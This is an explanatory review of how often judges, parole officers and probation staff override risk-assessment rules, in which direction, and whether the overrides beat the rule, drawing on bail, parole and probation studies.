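# Overriding decision rules: how often people do it, in which direction, and whether written reasons help

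## What counts as an override, and when does one improve on the rule?

An override is a decision by an authorised person to depart from a decision rule's recommendation in a particular case. A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a recommendation, most often by using a score with a cut-off. Courts consult such rules on bail, parole agencies on how closely to supervise people, child-protection hotlines on which calls to investigate, hospitals on which prescriptions are dangerous, and banks on which loans to make. In each setting, a person usually makes the final decision.

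Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Each score is a sum of points for recorded facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. Each pair of scores corresponds to a recommendation of release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. One defendant in the study scored 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest, so the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins. The judge also sees information that the scores leave out, such as a detailed description of the charges, and may override the rule by departing from the recommendation,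 for example by sending this defendant to jail.

Institutions allow overrides because a person may know a rare and informative fact that the rule does not include. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in court, gives the example of a gang tattoo. On average, though, statistical rules match or beat unaided judgment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites research from 1954 onwards in which such rules predicted better than people, while *Man and Machine* finds a more mixed record for the tools in criminal courts.

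### Direction, default and reasons

Overrides go two ways. A protective override goes towards more caution than the rule recommends, and a permissive override towards less.

| Field | Protective override | Permissive override |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Detain a defendant whom the rule marks for release | Release a defendant whom the rule marks for detention |
| Child welfare | Investigate a call that the rule rates low risk | Screen out a call that the rule rates high risk |
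| Prescribing | Withhold a drug that the rule permits | Prescribe a drug in spite of a warning |
| Lending | Refuse an applicant whom the score accepts | Lend to an applicant whom the score rejects |

"Protective" and "permissive" describe an override's direction, not whether it was right. Jailing a harmless person is a protective override, and giving a patient a medicine she badly needs, despite a mistaken warning, is a permissive one. "Caution" here means caution about the harm that the rule predicts, and it may harm someone else. For example, an investigation that protects a child also burdens a family who may have done nothing wrong.

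Different fields use different terms for the direction of an override. Lenders call overrides high-side or low-side. The Open Risk Manual, a wiki on risk management, defines a high-side override as refusing what the system would accept (protective, in the terms above) and a low-side override as accepting what the system would refuse. Parole researchers call overrides harsh or lenient.

The default is the decision that takes effect if nobody overrides the rule. In Georgia's parole system, for example, parolees with a risk score of 1 to 5 get standard supervision, those with 6 to 8 get high supervision, and those with 9 or 10 get specialised supervision, unless the officer chooses another level. Some institutions add a documented-reason requirement, which means the decision-maker must record in writing why they did not follow the rule.

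Companies that build advanced AI systems publish a looser kind of rule for themselves, called a safety policy, which ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards or reviews. An exception is an override of a safety policy, meaning a decision that departs from what the text requires or would permit by default. Deploying a model without a required safeguard is a permissive exception, and pausing a model that the policy would allow is a protective one. Lenders use "exception" more broadly. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), a compliance guide from Asurity, applies the word to any loan whose outcome or terms do not fully fit the lender's policies, and uses "override" for exceptions that depart from the lender's algorithm.

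### Two ways to count the same overrides

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that could have been overridden. The rate can change greatly depending on which recommendations are counted in the denominator.

Suppose a rule rates 800 of 1,000 cases low risk and 200 high risk. Staff raise 80 of the low-risk ratings (protective overrides) and lower 60 of the high-risk ratings (permissive overrides). The permissive rate is 30 percent, three times the protective rate of 10 percent, even though 80 of the 140 overrides, or 57 percent, are protective. A manager who looked only at the 57 percent would conclude that staff lean towards caution. That figure describes the typical override, but the separate rates are needed to see how staff's readiness to depart from the rule depends on what it recommended. A rule that rates most people low risk gives staff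 many more chances to be stricter than to be more lenient, so protective overrides can outnumber permissive ones even where staff mostly distrust the rule's warnings.

The bail city comes close to this pattern. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations. In Angelova and colleagues' figures, about 84 percent of cases received some form of release recommendation. If all the rest received detention recommendations, judges made about ten protective overrides and nine permissive ones per hundred cases. The counts are nearly equal even though judges overrode detention recommendations at more than four times the rate of release recommendations.

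When a rule has more than two levels, some recommendations can be overridden in only one direction. An officer in Georgia cannot increase supervision for a parolee who is already at the top level, so that parolee belongs in the denominator for permissive overrides but not for protective overrides.

### When an override pays

Whether an override improves on the rule depends on the chance of harm and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that a person will come to harm or do harm if nobody restricts them. Let C1 be the severity of a needless restriction, such as jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and C2 the severity of a missed harm.

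Restricting the person is a mistake only if no harm was coming, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Leaving the person alone is a mistake only if harm was coming, so its expected cost is p × C2. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) derive the same threshold, following Charles Elkan's 2001 work. They show that the derivation also works when correct decisions have costs, if one subtracts the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the mistake. C2 is then the extra cost of leaving a dangerous case alone compared with restricting it. If restriction would prevent only half of the harm, C2 is half as large and the threshold goes up.

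If a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Staff raised 80 people, so they break even if 16 of those people would otherwise have come to harm. If the true number is 24, leaving all 80 alone would have meant a loss of 24 × 4 = 96 units, while raising them means a loss of 56, one for each person restricted needlessly. Staff have reduced the loss by 40 units. If the true number is 8, leaving them alone would have meant a loss of 32 and raising them means a loss of 72, so staff have increased the loss by 40.

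Conversely, a permissive override, which lowers someone, improves on the rule when the chance of harm is below C1/(C1 + C2). Staff lowered 60 people, which improves on the rule only if fewer than 12 of them come to harm.

Meeting these conditions takes skill at picking cases. Suppose 8 percent of the 800 low-risk people would come to harm. Staff who raised 80 of them at random would get a group with a risk of about 8 percent, far below the 20 percent line. To improve on the rule, they must find a subgroup whose risk is more than two and a half times the average, using facts that the rule lacks or weighs badly. Even if a group of overrides improves on the rule overall, many of the individual overrides in it may not.

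Permissive overrides can be much easier to justify if the rule gives too many warnings. Suppose a rule issues 100 warnings and 5 are right. At the four-to-one ratio, which counts missed harm as four times as bad as needless restriction, obeying every warning produces 95 units of loss and overriding every warning produces 20. Someone who knew nothing about the individual cases would do better to ignore every warning, and someone who could identify the five correct ones would do better still by overriding only the other 95. Obeying every warning would be better than ignoring them all only if missed harm were more than 19 times as bad as needless restriction. A very high override rate may therefore be a sensible response to a poor rule, a possibility that matters a great deal for medication alerts. However, a rule with many false alarms can still be worth obeying. At four to one, this is true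 even of a rule that is wrong in three warnings out of four, because the 25 percent that are right exceed the 20 percent threshold.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* infers the ratio between C1 and C2 from the lowest risk at which someone would act. For example, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, has in effect judged a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that the ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant.

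A judge can therefore disagree with a rule because she wants a different overall release rate or because she ranks defendants differently, a distinction drawn by Angelova and colleagues. A judge who thinks missed harm is nine times as bad as needless detention will detain anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If the rule's cut-off is 20 percent, she will override it for everyone in between, even though she accepts all its risk estimates. She weighs the two errors differently from the rule, so her overrides are no evidence that she knows more about the defendants. A judge who ranks defendants differently claims to know better who is dangerous, and outcomes can in principle show whether she is right.

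### Measuring a rule's ranking

The usual measure of how well a rule ranks people is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the rule ranks a random person who had the outcome as riskier than a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools ranked the wrong person as riskier in roughly three out of ten such pairs.

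Researchers like the AUC because plain accuracy can mislead when an outcome is rare. If fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a rule that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time but useless. But the AUC measures only how well the estimates rank people. Halving every risk estimate leaves it unchanged, even though many people would then fall below a 20 percent cutoff. Using the cost threshold requires calibrated estimates, meaning that about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent risk go on to have the outcome. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report measures of calibration.

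A tool with a modest AUC can still forecast better than people do. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a pretrial tool with an AUC of 0.67, comparable to that of tools used in American courts, and showed its predictions to laypeople recruited online. The participants still forecast less accurately than the tool, though they were not judges and saw only short written profiles. To build and test the tool, Green and Chen started with records of 151,461 felony defendants and kept 47,141, partly because defendants who were not released before trial had no outcome to predict.

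### Outcomes that nobody sees

That gap is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence in the community. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions therefore hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

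Outcomes are recorded for only some overrides. When a judge releases someone against the rule, the result eventually appears in the files, but when a judge detains someone against the rule, the files can't show what that person would have done if released. D'Amour met the same problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlending company. Repayment data showed whether loan officers were right to approve applicants whom the model would have refused, but not whether they were right to refuse applicants whom it would have approved, because those applicants got no loan. In bail and lending, then, outcome data can't be used to check protective overrides. Child welfare can be the other way round. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for calls that staff screened in for investigation. Those outcomes can't be used to check permissive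 overrides, in which staff screen out a call that the rule rated high risk.

Giving each detained defendant the reoffending rate of released defendants with the same recorded facts assumes that the judge knew nothing else relevant to their risk. Such private knowledge is the whole case for letting her override. Suppose 100 defendants share a score, a judge detains 20 of them, and 8 of the other 80 reoffend. This method assigns the 20 a risk of 10 percent, and at the four-to-one ratio their detention looks like a mistake. But if the judge chose those 20 because of something in the courtroom that never entered the data, their true risk might be 40 percent and her decision a good one.

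Without such an assumption, the uncertainty is large but can be quantified. D'Amour, explaining results by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that when a single set of human decisions is compared with a rule acting alone, the unresolvable uncertainty is proportional to the share of protective overrides, which are cases that the person restricted and the rule would have let through. If the 80 raised cases in the earlier example were detentions, the staff might have prevented 80 harms or none. If a missed harm counts as much as four unnecessary detentions, the net effect is somewhere between a gain worth 80 missed harms and a loss worth 20, and the range cannot be narrowed using the case files. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem when they filled in the best and then the worst possible outcome for every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged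 from 0 to 98 percent. They addressed the problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differ in how many people they release.

### Decisions that change the outcome

A second difficulty, even when every outcome is visible, is that raising someone's risk level usually brings closer supervision, treatment or other services, which may prevent the predicted event. The p in the cost formula is the chance of harm *without* the restriction, but the records contain what happened with it.

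In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) followed 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. Within three years, police had rearrested 62 percent of those whose officers followed the tool, 63 percent of those whose officers lowered their supervision level, and 55 percent of those whose officers raised it. Judged as forecasts, the decisions to raise supervision look wrong, because that group had the lowest rearrest rate.

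Assamidanov and Powell conclude instead that closer supervision worked, cutting rearrest by 5 to 8 percentage points depending on which other facts they adjusted for, and that lowering people's supervision level had no detectable effect. They may well be right, but the officers did not choose at random whom to raise. The people they raised were slightly older than those left at the recommended level, and had more earlier arrests for violence and fewer for drugs and property offences. Some of them may have been less likely to be rearrested anyway. Assamidanov and Powell answer that officers raise people they consider more dangerous, so any hidden difference should make the benefit of supervision look smaller than it is. That holds only if the people officers consider more dangerous are also more likely to be rearrested for any new offence, including minor ones. A man with a violent record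 and few other arrests may seem dangerous to an officer without being especially likely to be rearrested for a minor offence such as shoplifting.

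## What happens when judges depart from a risk recommendation?

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the two six-point scores condense totals of up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. A defendant who scores 6 for new arrest gets a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score is. All other defendants get a recommendation for some form of release.

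The judge's report gives the details of the charges. It also gives the defendant's race, address and telephone number, which the rule does not use. A pretrial officer may add a recommendation to override the rule. Officers do this in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges generally decide from the report alone, before the hearing, which runs over a video link from the jail and usually lasts less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see nearly all the information the judges had.

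The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges, from October 2016 to March 2020. As noted earlier, judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations, which comes to 18 percent of all cases. The recommendations still influenced judges, whose release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switches from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* also found that recommendations sway bail judges, perhaps because they change the consequences a judge may face for a decision.

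### Comparing a judge with the rule

A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict rule would simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the rule at her own release rate. If she releases 85 percent of defendants, they ask what would have happened under a rule that released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. Let M(judge) be the share of her released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest, and M(rule) the share among the people whom the rule would have released. The effect of her discretion is

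ΔM = M(judge) − M(rule).

A judge who only wants to release more or fewer defendants keeps the rule's ranking, so her ΔM is zero. ΔM is positive if her ranking is worse than the rule's and negative if it is better.

Court records contain M(judge) but not M(rule), because judges jailed some of the people the rule would release. The researchers address this selective labels problem by using the court's rota. Judges work in shifts, so for arrests at the same time and place, chance largely decides who hears a case, and each judge sees much the same mix of people. Among defendants below a given score, one judge might release 80 percent, another 90 percent and a third nearly all. The third judge's records have almost no missing outcomes. Since her defendants resemble the other judges' defendants, her misconduct rate is close to what the rate for the whole low-score group would have been if every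 judge had released all of them.

For all 62 judges, the researchers plot the share of defendants each judge releases against the misconduct rate among those released. They fit a straight line and read off the misconduct rate at 100 percent release, which is 13.8 percent for defendants with a release recommendation. They repeat this at other score cut-offs to get M(rule) for every release rate they need.

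By this measure, 90 percent of judges do worse than the rule when they override it, and 10 percent do better. Discretion raises the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split between judges in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

They also estimate that 69 percent of judges would have seen less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. Releasing everybody would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the people judges actually released. Taken at face value, this means the people judges detained were less risky than those they released. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but if judges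 were good at spotting danger, releasing everybody should have raised the rate.

The method depends on the straight-line extrapolation being right. When the researchers extrapolate only as far as the most lenient judge and then assume the best and worst outcomes for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still do worse than the rule. The judges also don't seem to be pursuing some other kind of safety, since the results are similar when the researchers count only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weight each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges do worse than the rule.

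### What the better judges do differently

The estimates are too noisy to rate individual judges reliably, but a judge's results in the first half of her cases predict her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. The researchers divided the judges into a group very likely to do worse than the rule and a group with a better chance of beating it.

The two groups override equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They don't differ in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or whether they have a law degree. The only background difference is that judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

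To find out where the difference comes from, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the facts available to the rule. The two models perform almost identically, and slightly worse than the rule. The better judges outperform the model trained on their decisions, while the weaker judges do worse than theirs. So the two groups use the recorded facts similarly, and the difference comes from whatever else influences their decisions.

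Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges are less willing to release people who have no telephone number or who live out of state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They are more willing to release people who are charged with violence against an adult or whom a pretrial officer has flagged as a threat, and both of these facts predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and money.

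The weaker judges also seem to react more to bad news. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was concentrated among defendants whom the rule recommended releasing. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. The weaker group's release rate fell by 5.6 points while the better group's barely changed, but with so few judges the difference between the groups is uncertain. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall.

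Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges make good use of facts outside the score, but part of these judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set. They are less likely to set money bail and more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 percentage points) or drug and alcohol conditions (by 9.3 points). If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at choosing whom to release.

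### Judges who follow the rule more often

Comparing judges who often follow a rule with judges who rarely do also shows the effect of overrides. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) for the research institute RAND, examines cases in which a tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped to predict how often she followed it, but half of the variation remained unexplained by anything the researchers knew about the judges.

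The high followers released more than three times as many defendants as the low followers, but the recidivism rate was no different. That rate covers all the defendants assigned to each group of judges, including those who were jailed. Jail prevents some offences while it lasts, so equal rates suggest either that the extra people low followers detained would rarely have offended, or that detention made some of them more likely to offend afterwards. Anwar and colleagues conclude that low followers could release more people without reducing public safety, and that doing so would shrink racial disparities in detention. This conclusion depends on how well the two groups' caseloads match, because judges in different areas may see different defendants.

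In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Stevenson evaluated the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, where she noted that there was virtually no evidence on how such tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities in practice. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger effect for people rated low or moderate risk. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and she told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

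Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* adds that changes in the law had given judges more discretion to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used it. It also describes a 2019 study that found judges were more likely to override a release recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. They tended to treat "moderate" as nearly low risk for white defendants but as a warning for Black defendants. The magazine credits the study to Stevenson, but it is probably Albright's earlier work on Kentucky.

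### New York City and the problem of counting

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments (first hearings on a charge) from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool scores people from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend court. It recommended release on recognizance (release on a promise to return) for 88 percent of people overall and for 79 percent of those charged with violent felonies. Judges' decisions mostly matched the recommendations in misdemeanour cases but often differed from them in felony cases. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

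| Place and cases | Recommendation | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, all cases | Release in some form | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, all cases | Detention | 54% |
| New York City, misdemeanours | Release on recognizance | 17% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | Release on recognizance | 49% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release on recognizance | 70% |
| Harris County | Release | Up to 66% |

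These rates measure different things. The New York figures count supervised release as a departure from the recommendation, while the mid-Atlantic study counts it as release. Of New Yorkers charged with a violent felony and recommended for release on recognizance, 41 percent got bail or detention, and most of the remaining departures were supervised release. Some of those given bail presumably paid it and went home, and the mid-Atlantic study would have counted them as released too.

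New York law makes many of these protective overrides hard to defend, because a judge there may set bail only to make sure that the defendant returns to court, not to protect the public. A violent felony charge does not predict missed appearances, and 90 percent of the released people whom the tool had recommended for release attended every court date. Goh and colleagues also found that judges were stricter with people who had earlier convictions or warrants, or no stable address. The score already includes criminal history and housing, so these judges were in effect counting the same facts twice.

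Two points weaken the criticism. The 90 percent figure covers only people who were released, and those still in jail might have attended court less reliably. The statute also requires judges to consider certain factors whether or not those factors predict attendance. Amendments in 2022 added past use or possession of firearms, for example, so judges may have made some overrides to obey the law.

Judges' departures from the recommendation also differed by race. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 87 percent of Black people and 85 percent of white people. When it recommended release for people charged with violent felonies, judges granted it to 26 percent of Black people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 43 percent of white people. Adjusting for criminal history, housing and other recorded factors reduced the gap between Black and white people from 17 percentage points to 9. Part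 of the gap therefore comes from judges giving extra weight to facts that the score already includes, and part remains unexplained. Differences between boroughs were even larger in some cases. Judges followed the recommendation in 72 percent of nonviolent felony cases in the Bronx and in about 40 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had looked at the tool's recommendation. ideas42 (2021), a behavioural-design organisation, thought a clearer report would lead New York's judges to use it more. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of four other large American courts or similar bodies, reports that judges cited scores selectively, when the scores helped to justify a punitive decision. An override rate calculated from court files does not separate judges who weighed the recommendation and rejected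 it from judges who never read it.

### What happened when chance decided who saw the score

A randomised trial can measure the effect of the recommendation itself. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known pretrial tool. The PSA uses age and criminal history to produce two six-point scores, for missed court dates and new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. If both scores are 4 or lower and there is no flag, it recommends a signature bond, a signed promise to return. If either score is 6 or there is a flag, it recommends cash bail of $1,000 or more. In the remaining cases, it recommends a smaller amount.

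Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police affidavit about the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

Seeing the PSA made almost no difference overall to how often the judge ordered a signature bond. In the first year's cases, the judge ordered one for 705 of 948 defendants with the PSA (about 74 percent) and 705 of 943 without it (about 75 percent). These samples are large enough to rule out an average change of more than about five percentage points in either direction. There were hints that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, which could partly cancel out.

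According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analyses of the trial found that decisions made with the PSA agreed with its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Much of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because the judge also tended to be stricter with higher-scoring defendants when the scores were hidden. The rates of needless restriction and missed reoffending were no different with the PSA than without it.

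The trial is consistent with the 14-point drop in the mid-Atlantic city, which concerns defendants at the line between release and detention. In Dane County the judge was already choosing the most lenient option for three in four defendants, so a tool had less room to increase leniency. Kentucky's early gain followed a change in the law, which is a much bigger intervention than adding a page to the file, and the gain still faded.

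In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which use of the tools was associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysts rated the evidence as weak.

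The potential gains look much larger. In a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, letting an algorithm decide bail could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or incarceration by up to 41.9 percent. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This is far below 90 percent, but it is a minimum and measures something different. He found clear gains from replacing judges' decisions where they make such mistakes, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on the weight given to each of the two kinds of error.

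### The defence of judicial overrides

Judges know things the score leaves out, and the mid-Atlantic results show that this can help, since some judges do beat the rule. The weaker judges had the same reports but used them badly. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model trained to copy judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, which suggests that judges' consistent habits are often better than their departures from them.

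How a judge uses an extra fact also matters. Policy Research Associates, a research firm, reports that pretrial tools predict misconduct equally well regardless of a defendant's mental health or drug use. It advises courts not to override scores on those grounds, and to offer defendants with mental health or drug problems support rather than restrictions. This fits the behaviour of the better mid-Atlantic judges, who gave more weight to mental health and drug use and used treatment conditions more often.

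Another defence is that judges have aims besides prediction. This defence is weak for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. It is much stronger for sentencing, where judges may also consider what punishment a person deserves. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the tool's influence declined over time. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with departures towards leniency. A judge might reasonably think that a very young offender deserves less punishment even if he is more likely to reoffend, and data on reoffending cannot disprove that view.

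Judges' departures in Virginia were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The same defence does not cover this, because no legitimate aim of sentencing explains it. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the tool's diversion advice, fewer people would have been in prison, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it may understate the rise in reoffending if judges had good reasons for choosing whom to imprison. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac had already warned that such reforms do not always have the intended effect, partly because judges differ so much in their willingness to release low-risk people.

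Finally, the score may be wrong. Policy Research Associates describes a common tool that failed to predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group that earlier validation studies had not covered. In the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than a needless restriction. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, summarised in the 2026 review, found that the PSA's recommendations produced more errors than the judge's unaided decisions, especially more needless cash bail.

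This need not contradict the finding that 90 percent of mid-Atlantic judges do worse than their rule, because the two studies make different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations with their built-in cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues moved the rule's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranks defendants. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend bail for too many of them. A judge who overrides such a tool towards release may be correcting its cut-off, even if she is no better at judging which defendants are riskier.

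The mid-Atlantic figures allow a rough check on permissive overrides because the outcomes of released people are visible. Misconduct was 14.8 percentage points higher among people released against a detention recommendation than among people released in line with the rule. Combined with the overall rate of 15.9 percent, this implies that about 29 percent of the people released against a recommendation committed misconduct. By the formula for weighing the two errors, releasing this group was better than jailing all of it only if misconduct is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless detention. The releases therefore did more harm than good at the four-to-one ratio used earlier, but not at two to one.

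## Do probation and prison staff improve a risk score by adjusting it?

Probation officers and prison staff use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. They usually do the scoring themselves, and they may then change the result.

*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) describes the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a risk tool that Québec introduced in 2008. Staff mark 43 items as present or absent, on subjects such as criminal record, work, family, companions and drug use, and each item present adds a point. A score of 0 to 4 means very low risk, 5 to 10 low, 11 to 19 moderate, 20 to 29 high, and 30 or more very high. Other parts of the form record facts that add no points, such as mental health problems.

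Staff may then move the person to another category, which is called a professional or clinical override. For example, a man with 9 points is low risk, but an officer who finds him threatening might raise him to moderate or high. Upward overrides are called protective and downward ones permissive. Under the LS/CMI manual, staff may raise someone by any number of categories but lower them by only one.

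American federal probation officers use a similar tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). It turns 15 facts into a score from 0 to 18 and then into one of four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high.

### How often staff override, and in which direction

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), followed 259,571 people on federal supervision for two years after their first PCRA. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario, which has its own version of the Level of Service tool. Frechette and Lussier studied 15,744 people who received short prison terms or community sentences in Québec.

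Two smaller Canadian studies covered other groups. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) examined 3,646 adults on probation or released from custody. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) examined 597 young people in Québec whom staff had assessed with the youth version of the LS/CMI. The override rates in the table are shares of all people assessed.

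| Group | People assessed | Override rate | Share of overrides that went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |
| Ontario adults | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
| Québec adults | 15,744 | 4.1% | 76% |
| Canadian adults on probation or released from custody | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |
| Québec youths | 597 | 32.5% | 93% |

Federal officers were far more likely to raise a person's risk level than to lower it, even allowing for the fact that more people could be raised than lowered. Cohen and colleagues' counts imply that officers raised about 11.5 percent of the people they could have raised and lowered about 0.14 percent, or one in 700, of those they could have lowered.

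Guay and Parent's sample is the exception, since staff lowered the ratings of 144 people and raised those of 93. Override rates also vary widely across studies of young people. In *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, Schmidt, Killen and colleagues (2024) found a rate of 10.8 percent among 1,259 youths, a third of the rate in the Québec youth study. Frechette and Lussier cite other youth studies with rates of up to 58.7 percent.

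### Who gets an override

Frechette and Lussier used a decision tree to find out whose risk scores staff were most likely to override. This statistical method repeatedly splits a group by whichever recorded characteristic best separates people whose scores were overridden from the rest.

The score mattered most in whether staff overrode it. They overrode the scores of 12.6 percent of people with 10 points or fewer, nearly always upwards, and 2.3 percent of everyone else. Among the low scorers, the rate was 29.8 percent for those convicted of a violent or sexual offence and 6.3 percent for the others. For low scorers with a violent or sexual offence who also seemed intimidating or controlling, the rate was 54.1 percent, and all of these overrides were upwards.

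Staff also overrode scores more often for older people, people with jobs and people who had finished high school. These groups tend to have lower scores, which leaves more room to raise them.

Staff also seem more likely to override a score when it is near a cut-off. The people whom Québec staff raised were on average 3.2 points from the next category up, while those whom staff lowered were 6.1 points from it. Part of this gap arises because the two lowest categories cover only five or six points each, so a low scorer is always fairly close to the next one. But in Schmidt and colleagues' youth sample, overrides were also more common near the top of the moderate category.

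In the federal system, the type of offence matters partly because official policy allows officers to make a *policy override* for certain groups: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Any other override is *discretionary* and needs its own justification. Of all people under supervision, 4.8 percent received a policy override for a sex offence, 0.7 percent received one for another policy reason, and 5.1 percent received a discretionary override.

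The sex-offence overrides worked much like a second rule added to the score. They put 93 percent of the people they applied to at the highest level, including 90 percent of those who had scored low. Discretionary overrides were milder, and three-quarters of the low scorers who received one moved up a single level.

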